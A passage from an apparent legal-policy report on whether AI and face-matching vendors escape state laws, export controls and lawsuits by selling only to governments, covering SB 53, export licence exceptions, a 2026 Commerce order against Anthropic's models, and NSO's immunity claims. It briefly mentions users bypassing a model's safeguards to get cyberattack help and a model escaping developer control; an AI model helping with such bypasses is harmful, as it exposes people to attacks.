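SB 53 applies to developers based on how much computation they use to train a model, so they have much less room to avoid it by choosing their customers. A model counts as a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train such a model, before it has sold anything. If the company and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models.

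Selling only to government does not in itself exempt a developer from these laws. The duty to publish a report begins when the developer makes a new model available to a third party, and a defence department is a third party. The customer matters only in the clause on conflicting federal contracts and in the definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. A developer therefore need not assess the risk that the army will lawfully use its model to kill people, but it must still consider whether a thief could steal the model or whether the model could escape the developer's control.

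A company that sold only to a few agencies might also avoid the heaviest duties by earning less than $500 million a year, but the same exemption would apply to a company of that size that sold only to hospitals. Few companies of that size could pay for a training run above the threshold of 10^26 operations without a rich investor. The computation threshold exempts far more defence contractors than any clause about customers, since most military software, including face matching, needs only a tiny fraction of that computation.

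### Federal rules and proposals

The federal government's main rules on its own use of AI bind agencies and affect suppliers mostly through their contracts with those agencies. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and give people a way to challenge decisions. It does not cover AI used as part of a national security system.

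Federal law defines a national security system by its function, and the definition includes systems that a contractor runs for an agency. It covers intelligence work, the command of military forces, equipment that is part of a weapon, and systems critical to military or intelligence missions. It excludes routine administrative uses such as payroll and personnel management. A customer buying for a national security system therefore asks the supplier for less paperwork under these rules, though it may ask for more under its own. The Biden administration issued a separate framework for AI in national security systems in October 2024. None of these documents exempts the supplier from a state law like the Illinois Act.

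Congress has not passed a general AI law that a contractor would need an exemption from. Three proposals from late 2026 would change that: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news site Transformer. None is law, so a company gains nothing under them today by selling only to government customers.

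If one of these bills passes, its effect on a developer that sells only to the government will depend partly on when its duties begin. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and a developer could argue that handing a model to one agency under a secret contract is not a release. That argument would be harder to make under the SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies before the developer had chosen a buyer.

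### The example vendor

Suppose the vendor hosts its face-matching system and scans the faces of people in Illinois without their consent. At stage 1 its only customer is the US Defense Department, and it cannot safely rely on section 25(e), which does not mention federal agencies. At stage 2 it adds an Illinois police force and is exempt for the scans it makes under that contract. At stage 3 it must get consent for the scans it makes for the private security firm, but it keeps the exemption for its police work. In Texas, the security firm's search for shoplifters could fall under the exemption for systems that detect crime. SB 53 does not apply to the vendor at any stage, because its system is far too small.

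## Do export controls make sales to governments easier or harder?

Export controls make some sales to governments easier and others harder, depending mainly on which government is buying. American rules waive the licence requirement for many shipments to US agencies and allied ministries. But for hacking tools and some encryption products, American rules treat many foreign governments as riskier customers than private companies in the same countries. European rules also ease some government sales and restrict others.

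### How an export control works

An exporter first checks its product against its government's control lists, which describe weapons and dual-use items in technical terms. It then looks up the destination, because an entry may require a licence for some countries and not others. For example, advanced AI chips match an entry on the American list that requires a licence for Kuwait but not for Japan. A Texas company that wants to ship the chips to Kuwait must apply for a licence or find a licence exception, a standing permission to ship if the sale meets certain conditions.

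Whether a sale needs an export licence can depend on the buyer and the intended use. Even a product that is not on a control list needs an American licence if the exporter knows it is going to a military intelligence service in one of several countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. An AI company in California may therefore need a licence before its foreign engineers can work on a controlled item.

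### When a government buyer helps

License Exception GOV has one part for the US government and another for its allies. Its text is in *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a page of eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations. Under the first part, a company can ship an item without a licence to a US agency for its official use, for instance at an American base in Germany. It can also ship to an American contractor abroad if the company has a contract with a US agency and the item is solely for that agency's use. For joint programmes with foreign governments, the company needs written authorisation from the responsible agency, specifying the items and recipients.

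The agency's support contractors can share its permission only if they work in a government facility or under a government employee's direct supervision. Private security contractors do not qualify, even inside a government building.

The second part covers "cooperating governments", meaning the national governments of Singapore, Taiwan and a list of countries that includes Japan and most NATO members. Their civilian agencies must use the item within the territory of a cooperating government, but their armed forces can also use it elsewhere. The French national police would qualify but a city police force probably would not, because the exception refers to national governments. This part excludes the most sensitive items, as well as controlled encryption and cybersecurity products.

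Weapons fall under separate rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. According to eCFR's *Transfers by or for the United States Government*, a company needs no licence to deliver a defence item to a US agency at that agency's request. To deliver it to anyone else without a licence, the company needs the agency's written direction or an international agreement. The transfer must serve a purpose for which the agency itself could make it without a licence, such as a foreign aid programme. The exemption does not override arms embargoes, and the State Department must usually approve any later change of user or use. Neither this exemption nor GOV applies when an agency only forwards goods for a private firm.

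eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation* sets out a broader exemption, which allows defence trade among Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States without a licence. The exemption covers approved private companies as well as government agencies, so a seller doesn't need a government customer to use it.

In the EU, Directive 2009/43/EC normally requires prior authorisation for transfers of military products between member states. Article 4 lets a member state waive this requirement when the supplier or recipient is a government body or part of the armed forces. If Germany had adopted this waiver, a German company would not need prior authorisation to sell targeting software to the Dutch army. Even without the waiver, Germany must publish a general licence for sales to other member states' armed forces, so companies do not have to apply for individual licences. The directive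 covers only transfers inside the EU, so it does not ease sales to Britain or Saudi Arabia.

How far these rules help an AI company depends on its product:

| Product | License Exception GOV | US exemption for government transfers and EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| General AI model or ordinary face-matching software | Seldom needed, because such software rarely matches a list entry | Do not apply |
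| AI software designed for a weapon | Usually does not apply, because the arms rules govern it | Can apply |
| Advanced AI chips | Can apply, and has a clause for microelectronics supplied under US government contracts | Do not apply to ordinary commercial chips |
| Hacking tools and controlled encryption | Can apply to US agencies, but not to allied governments | Apply only if the product is on a military list |

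The GOV exception depends on who the customer is, but it applies to each shipment separately, so a company gains nothing under it by turning other buyers away. A chipmaker can use it to ship to a NATO agency and still apply for an ordinary licence to sell to a Kuwaiti bank.

### When a government buyer hurts

US export regulations include a licence exception for encryption products, called ENC (section 740.17). Under this exception, a company can sell some more sensitive products, including code-breaking tools and some unpublished source code, to private customers in most countries once it has submitted the products for classification. To sell them to a government body outside a list of close allies, the company generally needs a licence, though the rule makes some allowance for less sensitive public bodies buying network equipment. State-owned banks and telephone companies do not count as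 government customers under this rule.

The exception for hacking tools and internet surveillance systems, called ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports), makes a similar distinction. It excludes nearly all government customers in countries that the United States associates with weapons proliferation or other security risks, including Saudi Arabia. A seller could therefore export a tool without a licence to a private bank in Riyadh that wants to test its own defences, but not to the Saudi interior ministry. Whoever the customer is, the exception does not apply if the seller has reason to know that someone will use the tool to enter a computer system without its owner's permission.

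These restrictions cover contractors more readily than GOV's benefits do. ACE counts anyone acting on a government's behalf as a government customer. GOV's ban on sales to the police, armed forces and intelligence services of the most heavily embargoed countries also covers contractors who perform functions for them. The test for sharing a US agency's permission is much stricter, because the contractor must work on the agency's premises or under its supervision.

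Article 5 of Regulation 2021/821, the EU's main rule on surveillance exports, covers cyber-surveillance items that are on no control list. The regulation defines cyber-surveillance items as dual-use products specially designed for covertly watching people through data from information and telecommunication systems. A company must get an export licence if its national authority tells it that such a product may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the company discovers this through its own checks, it must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

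The article does not single out government buyers, but states carry out most internal repression, so a sale to an interior ministry raises more suspicion than a sale to a retailer. The AI Act does not address this issue because it has no rule on exports.

Face recognition is a borderline case. Under the European Commission's 2024 guidelines on Article 5, software for analysing stored video may qualify, but only if the developer specially designed it for covert surveillance. A system that picks demonstrators out of street-camera recordings might meet that condition, but one that opens office doors would not. An exporter therefore has a reason to describe its product as a general tool with many civilian uses. Under the AI Act, the same company would want to describe it as exclusively military, and a regulator who saw both descriptions could use each to challenge the other.

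### Chips and model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped chip exports country by country and put the weights of some advanced models on the export control list. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation" (quoted in Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026).

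The administration promised to replace the AI Diffusion Rule. The law firm Jenner & Block set out several possibilities in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, including stricter worldwide licensing and new controls aimed at places where smugglers operate. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued a rule closer to the second. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, by the investment newsletter writer Gayed (2026), says the same measure formally repealed the old rule.

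Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the new requirements, in force since 19 November. The rule restores earlier licence requirements for advanced chips sent to three groups of countries, including those under US arms embargoes. It adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that buyers there will pass chips on. It also requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another embargoed country. BIS (2026) presents this as a way to stop customers using remote access to get around limits on physical shipments.

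In the five added countries, the rule favours American companies over local governments. A user headquartered in the United States can receive chips in these countries without a licence if the exporter reports the transaction, so an American cloud company in Malaysia can get them more easily than the Malaysian defence ministry can. Singapore's government may be better placed than Malaysia's, because the GOV exception counts it as a cooperating government. That would help only if none of the exception's exclusions covered the chips and the November rule still allowed its use for them.

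The control on model weights had little effect. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, noted in June that BIS was not enforcing it. The control's list entry came from the Diffusion Rule, so the formal repeal of that rule should have removed it. BIS can still require a licence for a particular model by writing to its developer.

A developer that sells only to governments also cannot use one of the exemptions from export controls. American regulations exempt software that its owner has published widely, and this has so far covered open-weight models, which anyone can download. A company that delivers its weights only to government customers cannot claim to have published them.

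### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to deny its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered even the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone.

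The government believed that users could bypass Fable's safeguards and get help with cyberattacks. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the danger as a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen found only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both accounts and calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

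The department issued an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for a particular transaction and takes effect without public consultation. It had previously used such letters mainly to restrict chip sales to China. The department cited the rule on military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China as legal authority, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. According to Harvard Law Review, the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve. The department also cited a statutory power to impose interim controls on emerging technology.

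It is doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a question to a server in the United States and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the source code. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and Harvard Law Review calls it a considerable stretch to treat a model's answers as a release of the model. Rozenshtein suggests a narrower argument for the government, that an answer explaining how to build a controlled hacking tool might itself be controlled technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. On 23 June, Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, sued over the order.

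If the traditional view is right, an American supplier is better off hosting a model for a foreign ministry than delivering a copy, because delivering a copy is an export and running the model on its own servers is not. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, a European supplier with only foreign customers is better off delivering the software.

The order gave allied governments no advantage over other foreign customers. The regulations define foreign nationals to include organisations incorporated outside the United States, so an allied defence ministry would have counted as one. A developer that served only US agencies and employed only Americans would not have had to cut anyone off.

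Two weeks later, the department openly made access depend on who the customer was. In a letter of 26 June that Reddie quotes, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic would no longer need a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the entities named in an annex. These were major American companies and government agencies, and the permission covered their foreign employees. The government chose which customers were on the list, so Anthropic could not have added its other buyers by refusing to sell to private companies.

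The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Access began to return on 1 July.

The episode also changed how other developers release models. An executive order of 2 June had created a voluntary framework for government review before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration approved a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the threat of export controls makes the framework voluntary in name only. The think tank is a political opponent of the administration,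 but the sequence of events supports its view that developers now have a strong reason to agree to the government's requests.

The administration finished the framework in August without publishing it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, asks which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Until the administration answers the second question, a developer that plans to rely on sales to allied governments cannot be sure it will be allowed to deliver its next model to them.

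### Why a licence does not replace product regulation

Export licensing officials mostly examine the recipient, which weakens any argument by a licensed company that the state has already examined its product and further regulation is unnecessary. Under the GOV licence exception, an exporter has to establish which agency is buying, where it will use the item and whether the item is on an excluded list. The exception does not require the exporter to measure how often the product makes mistakes.

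Suppose a face-matching system misidentifies women with dark skin much more often than men with light skin. The exporter can ship it to an allied ministry with little or no review because the ministry is a trusted customer, but the trust between the two governments does not protect the people the system misidentifies. The AI Act would require the provider of a high-risk system to test its accuracy and examine its training data for bias. Data protection law would require a lawful basis for collecting the images of faces.

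Article 5 of the EU's export regulation comes closer to protecting the people affected, and American officials can consider human rights when reviewing licence applications. But the main concern in both cases is what the buyer might do deliberately. A police force that intends no abuse but arrests the wrong person because of a software error would raise no concern under Article 5.

The June order is a better counterexample, because it did concern a product's behaviour. Commerce objected to weak safeguards in Fable and restored access after Anthropic promised improvements. But the danger was that foreigners would use the model in an attack, and an order limited to foreigners would have left every American user with the same unsafe product. The order reached Americans only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block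 unsafe releases, but asked for a transparent process based on technical facts.

Export controls also do little to help people challenge a system. Commerce does not normally publish its "is informed" letters, and the June letter became public only because Bloomberg obtained it. Someone who is misidentified abroad would rarely learn which licence or exception covered the sale. A sale within one country usually involves no export, so a supplier to its own government can avoid these controls without meeting any standard for accuracy or fairness.

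### The example vendor

At stage 1, an American vendor selling ordinary face-matching software to the British defence ministry will seldom need a licence, because such software rarely matches a list entry. The vendor would need one to sell to a military intelligence service in China or Russia, even if the software is unlisted. Article 5 can require a licence when an EU vendor sells a system specially designed for covert surveillance to a non-allied ministry that plans to track dissidents. At stage 2, selling to a foreign police force raises the same concern about repression. At stage 3, selling to a private security firm raises less suspicion unless the firm works for a foreign government. An American vendor that adds advanced chips to the package must check the destination again at every stage.

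## Does a government customer's immunity protect its supplier?

A government customer's immunity usually does not protect its supplier. In the United States, where most of the leading cases were decided, a federal appeals court refused to let a spyware company share the immunity of the foreign governments that buy from it. Companies that work for the US government have only a defence that covers what the government told them to do. Secrecy sometimes protects a supplier better than a claim of immunity or this defence.

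A company that falls outside a regulation has no duties under it, whereas a company with immunity from suit may have broken a duty, but the court cannot hear the claim. A seller whose exemption has failed may try claiming immunity next. Immunity would protect it more broadly than the exemption, by blocking claims under many laws at once, including those on hacking, negligence and breach of contract. In Britain, the Upper Tribunal rejected Clearview's related argument about comity. In the United States, NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, claimed its customers' immunity outright.

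### NSO's claim

NSO's Pegasus spyware lets a customer secretly intercept the messages on a phone, take screenshots and copy its contacts. In October 2019 WhatsApp sued NSO in California, alleging that NSO had used its servers without permission to send malicious code to about 1,400 phones. The targets included journalists, human rights activists and dissidents, according to Lawfare's *Unpacking WhatsApp’s Legal Triumph Over NSO Group*. NSO answered that it sold Pegasus only to governments, under Israeli export licences, for police and security work. It said it had acted as its customers' agent and claimed "conduct-based immunity", a judge-made doctrine that protects foreign officials from lawsuits over their official acts.

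The trial judge, Phyllis Hamilton, rejected the claim in 2020 because NSO had not shown that hearing the case would mean enforcing a rule of law against a foreign state. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reached the same result for a broader reason. It held in *WhatsApp Inc. v. NSO Group Technologies Limited* (Forrest, 2021) that a company can claim foreign sovereign immunity only under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976.

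The Act protects foreign states and their agencies. A company qualifies only if it is an organ of the state or the state owns most of its shares, and NSO met neither condition. NSO argued that the Act does not address private companies, so they could still claim immunity under judge-made law, as the Supreme Court had allowed individual officials to do in *Samantar v. Yousuf* (2010). Forrest replied that the Act does not address individuals but does define which companies qualify, so Congress must have meant to exclude the rest. She added that NSO's reading would have the odd result that a state-owned company loses its immunity for commercial acts while a private company with weaker ties to the state could keep it for the same acts.

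WhatsApp disputed that all of NSO's customers were governments. Forrest called the point immaterial because NSO would have lost even if they all were. By contrast, Clearview won the first ruling in its British case because all its customers were governments.

Forrest's rule binds only courts in the Ninth Circuit, and others have been less strict. In *Butters v. Vance International* (2000), the Fourth Circuit gave immunity to an American company that had acted as a foreign state's agent, though Forrest doubted that its reasoning had survived later Supreme Court rulings. NSO Group (2022) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether a foreign government's private agent can ever claim judge-made immunity, but the Court declined to hear the case in January 2023. Outside the Ninth Circuit, a company that a foreign state had directed step by step would therefore still have an argument for immunity.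 NSO's argument would have been weak even there, because it said that its customers operated Pegasus and that it only advised them and helped with the set-up. That account distanced NSO from any misuse but also made it look like an ordinary supplier.

### Damages, an injunction and an appeal

In December 2024 Hamilton found NSO liable under federal and Californian computer-crime laws and for breaching WhatsApp's terms of service. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $444,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages (SecurityWeek, 2025). Hamilton considered the punitive award excessive and in October 2025 cut it to $4,002,471 (MLex, *US judge issues permanent injunction against NSO, cuts damages in spyware case*, 2025), exactly nine times the compensation. This brought the final judgment to $4,447,190.

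The same order permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp and its users. NSO had warned that such a ban could "force NSO out of business", in a filing quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. But CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users* notes that the injunction does not bind NSO's customers. A government that already has the software could therefore keep using it, at least until WhatsApp repairs the flaw it depends on. The court could restrain the supplier without giving orders to any government, which weakens the argument that suing a supplier amounts to suing the state.

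NSO appealed the liability findings, the injunction and the damages in November 2025. The Record's *Judge rules that NSO cannot continue to install spyware via WhatsApp* reports that Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal. MLex's *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation* (2026) reports that NSO was still filing arguments in August 2026. The appeals court had announced no ruling by early December.

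### Defences for American contractors

A company that works for the US government can use two defences that NSO could not, because both rest on American federal authority. The older comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). A contractor had built dikes on the Missouri River on the government's instructions, and the diverted water washed away almost 100 acres of a farm. The Supreme Court held that the contractor was not liable. This defence applies only if the government validly authorised and directed the work and the contractor stayed within its instructions.

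In February 2026, the Supreme Court rejected some contractors' argument that this protection, which they called "derivative sovereign immunity", spared them a trial. The case was *GEO Group v. Menocal* (reproduced by FindLaw). GEO ran an immigration detention centre in Colorado under a federal contract. It made detainees clean the common areas without pay, under threat of up to 72 hours in solitary confinement, and paid them $1 a day for other work. The trial court found that the contract did not require GEO to adopt these policies, and GEO tried to appeal before trial.

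All nine justices agreed that it could not. Justice Kagan explained for the majority that an immunity protects even a defendant that broke the law, whereas Yearsley protects a contractor only if it acted lawfully. She added that the government's immunity does not pass to its contractors. NSO could appeal at once because it claimed an immunity, and that dispute ended more than three years after WhatsApp sued. A contractor that relies on Yearsley must now go through the whole trial before appealing. Law360's *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Gov't Contractor Litigation* (2026) predicts that this will change how contractors price the risk of federal work.

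The other defence, from *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), concerns the design of equipment. A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father blamed an escape hatch that opened outwards, as the government's contract required. The U.S. Supreme Court held that state law on design defects in military equipment gives way if three conditions are met:

- the government approved "reasonably precise specifications";
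- the equipment conformed to them;
- the supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The reason is that nobody can sue the government over its own choice of design, and a suit against the manufacturer would challenge the same choice.

In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), decided in April, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to extend either defence. A Taliban operative employed by a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor, had blown himself up at an American base in Afghanistan, killing five people. An injured soldier sued Fluor for failing to supervise the man, and an Army investigation had found that Fluor broke the Army's instructions. A lower court had barred the suit because it arose from combat. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, holding that *Boyle* protects a contractor only where the government directed the specific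 conduct that the suit challenges.

The opinion also bears on regulation. A state can regulate a federal contractor like any other company unless a federal statute prevents it. The majority cited a Second World War case in which the Court applied a state's milk-price rules to a dairy that supplied soldiers on a military base.

Justice Alito objected in dissent that a trial would invite a jury to judge military decisions and let Fluor demand sensitive documents to shift the blame. His objection is strongest when a supplier's mistake is hard to separate from a commander's. If an officer lowers the confidence level at which a targeting system reports a match, and the system then picks out a civilian, a jury can hardly judge the software without judging the officer. The majority's rule partly answers the objection, because a claim that really attacks the military's own decision can still fail.

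### Standard and custom-built AI products

Suppose soldiers at an American base detain a visitor because face-matching software mistook him for a suspect, and he sues the software company for negligent design. If the Army bought the company's standard product, both defences will probably fail. Boyle generally does not cover standard products. Yearsley does not help either, because the Army authorised the company to supply a face-matching system but did not tell it to build one with that flaw.

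The company has a much stronger defense if the Army designed the system. The contract might set a low score for reporting a match and rule out a second check to keep the queue at the gate moving. If the company warned the Army that this would produce more false matches, and the visitor's claim is about the low score or the missing check, Boyle should protect the company and Yearsley might. Neither would protect it if the error came from poor training data that the contract did not mention.

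| Protection | Standard product | Product built to a government's specification |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign sovereign immunity | None for a private company in the Ninth Circuit | None in the Ninth Circuit; arguable elsewhere if the foreign state closely directed the work |
| Yearsley, for US government work | Fails unless the government ordered the act that caused the harm | Covers what the government lawfully ordered |
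| Boyle, for US military equipment | Generally fails | Covers features that the government specified, if the supplier followed the specification and gave the necessary warnings |

The *Boyle* defence fits even a custom-built AI system less well than it fits a helicopter. A drawing can specify which way a helicopter's hatch opens, but no official specifies the millions of numbers that a face-matching model learns in training. The contract is more likely to require a result, such as a minimum share of correct matches. The Supreme Court gave a similar example in *Boyle*, and repeated it in *Hencely*, of a contract that specifies only how much an air conditioner must cool. The manufacturer can meet both that contract and a state's safety rules, so it has no defence for leaving out a safety feature.

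The duty to warn also discourages testing, because it covers only dangers that the supplier knows about. A company that never compares its error rates for light and dark skin has nothing to disclose. A buyer can solve this problem by requiring the tests in the contract.

### Secrecy in place of immunity

A supplier without immunity can still avoid judgment if the evidence can't be used in court. In American courts, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep out evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), five men alleged that a Boeing subsidiary had planned the flights on which the CIA took them to be tortured. The government intervened, and the Ninth Circuit dismissed the case six to five because a trial would have risked exposing secrets. The dismissal protected the company almost as fully as immunity would have,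 but the privilege belongs to the government, so a supplier has this protection only when its customer chooses to invoke it.

A classified contract can prevent a lawsuit from starting, since someone harmed by a secret system may never learn who built it. Once a case begins, the same secrecy can hurt the supplier, which has to show the court its instructions to rely on Yearsley or Boyle.

A foreign government's secrets get less protection. According to Davis Polk, which represented WhatsApp, NSO argued that the code for Pegasus was a state secret that it could not lawfully produce in the United States. Hamilton applied a test that weighs the importance of the evidence against the foreign state's interests, among other factors, and ordered NSO to produce the code. In the ruling that found NSO liable, she penalised it for failing to produce the source code as ordered. Leaked files published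 in 2024 suggest that Israeli officials seized documents from NSO's offices in 2020 to keep them out of the case.

Diplomatic pressure had a more direct effect before 1976, when the State Department advised courts on whether to grant immunity. Forrest recounts that the department sometimes recommended immunity for political reasons, against its own policy. The 1976 Act gave these decisions to the courts. A friendly government can still lobby Washington on a supplier's behalf, but the State Department can no longer settle a company's claim to immunity.

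A company that sues can also lose because it needs to keep secrets. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt for breaking the injunction. A Meta security engineer said he had found 23 new WhatsApp accounts with technical signs of NSO testing, but WhatsApp would not explain in detail how he had identified them, because it feared this would help spyware companies avoid detection. Hamilton called this a "calculated risk" and refused the request in October (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Apple had dropped its suit against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason. It is hard to enforce an injunction if proving a breach means revealing how to avoid detection. Access Now, a digital rights group, goes too far in arguing that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity" for the industry, since WhatsApp won its main case.

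Individual victims have had less success than WhatsApp. Journalists at El Faro, a Central American news organisation, sued NSO in California in 2022 over at least 226 Pegasus infections of staff phones. The trial court first dismissed the case, ruling that California was an inconvenient place to hear it. An appeals court revived it, but the trial court dismissed it again on 30 September 2026, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*. The journalists plan to appeal. EPIC, an American privacy group, argues that NSO can no longer call California inconvenient, because NSO's witnesses testified there in the WhatsApp trial.

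### Blacklists and purchasing bans

A government can also act against a vendor without deciding whether the vendor is exempt or immune. In November 2021, days before the Ninth Circuit ruled, the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List. American companies now need a licence to send NSO any goods, software or technology covered by US export rules. A company that sells only to governments still has to buy computers and software, so the listing can hurt it by restricting what its suppliers can send it. In June 2026 WhatsApp (2026) still described NSO as blacklisted. But the listing did not close the company, and CyberScoop reports that American investors have since taken control of it.

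Governments can directly counter the strategy of selling only to governments by banning purchases. In March 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that threatened American security or that foreign governments had used against activists and journalists. The order did not bar other commercial spyware. In September 2024 Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a $2 million contract with Paragon, another spyware company. Officials paused the contract for review, and the agency revived it in August 2025.

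The Treasury has also eased some financial sanctions. In 2024 it froze the American assets of people and companies behind Intellexa, which sells the Predator spyware, but in December 2025 it removed three of those people from its sanctions list. An administration can impose or lift such sanctions much faster than a court can decide a case like WhatsApp's.

### The example vendor

Suppose the vendor's software falsely matches a man, who sues the vendor in California. At stage 1, if the vendor's only customer is the British defence ministry, it cannot share the ministry's immunity. If the customer is the US Defense Department, the vendor has a defence only for what the department ordered or specified, which is probably very little for a standard product. At stage 2, the vendor cannot share a foreign police force's immunity, and the two federal defences are unlikely to apply if the customer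 is a city police force. At stage 3, the private security firm has no immunity to share. The vendor would be best protected if it built only what the Defense Department had designed and followed the department's orders. Its claim to a government's protection weakens as it decides more for itself what to build and whom to sell it to.

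## Could a developer live on exempt customers alone?

A small company with a specialised product could probably live on exempt customers alone, as Clearview has more or less done since 2020. A developer of large general-purpose models probably could not, because governments pay too little to replace the revenue from its other customers. Either kind of company would also depend heavily on a few government buyers and find it hard to refuse their requests.

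### When turning away private customers pays

Vogiatzoglou argues that building AI solely for national security to avoid the AI Act "might simply not prove profitable". One reason is that the Act's requirements for accuracy, transparency and security are fairly basic, so escaping them saves little. Useful AI also tends to start with commercial providers and reach the military later, so a company without civilian customers loses the usual way of paying for development. Privacy International, by contrast, warns that a ban on a commercial practice may not remove the incentive to pursue it "when attractive government contracts are on the line".

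Both can be right, because they describe different products. If a company can lawfully sell its product to civilians, it must weigh the profit from those sales against the cost of complying. Yew and colleagues cite estimates of up to €400,000 for a system. A company that could earn more than that from insurers or hospitals would lose money by turning them away. But if the law bans the product for civilian buyers, the company gives up no civilian profit by selling only to the government, and it can still gain from those contracts.

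Clearview is close to the second case, since its settlement with the ACLU bars most private American customers from its face database. The company does not publish its accounts, but its Chicago police contract, at about $25,000 a year, allows a rough estimate of its revenue. If all of the roughly 2,200 organisations that had used the tool by 2020 had paid that much, Clearview would have earned about $55 million a year. Its real revenue at the time was probably much lower, because some users had only tried the tool and few police forces are as large as Chicago's.

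Even $55 million a year would support only a fairly small company, and it is less than Clearview's total European fines, which the company is not known to have paid. Privacy International says Clearview is still expanding. The company has entered Argentina, received contracts without competition, and tried to sell to schools, which may mean that police budgets alone do not offer enough growth.

Larger security suppliers tend to keep civilian customers. Palantir, whose Maven software the American military uses to analyse intelligence and find targets, also sells to businesses. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) describes two European companies with products for both markets. Indra, a Spanish company, offers IndraMind, a system for automating critical operations in defence and for modernising civil infrastructure. HENSOLDT, a German sensor maker,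 has developed mission computers that can connect military sensors to the electronics of civilian aircraft.

Both companies take part in projects funded by the European Defence Fund, the EU's budget for military research. Indra leads a €13.5 million project on defending military networks, and HENSOLDT is one of several companies in an €18 million project on AI that works with little data. Grants of this size can pay for a research team but not for a large company. They may not free a company from regulation either. Vogiatzoglou notes that systems developed with EU security research money must comply with EU law.

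### What the Pentagon pays for general-purpose models

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of the paperwork, which Biddle obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to military intelligence and "warfighting". These prototypes became the basis of tools that the Pentagon now runs on its classified networks.

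Anthropic's two-year agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, the company feared that a complete break with federal agencies and defence contractors would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Its annual revenue must therefore be at least $2 billion, so the agreement could have supplied no more than 5 per cent of it. The share is negligible for Google, whose parent company takes in hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

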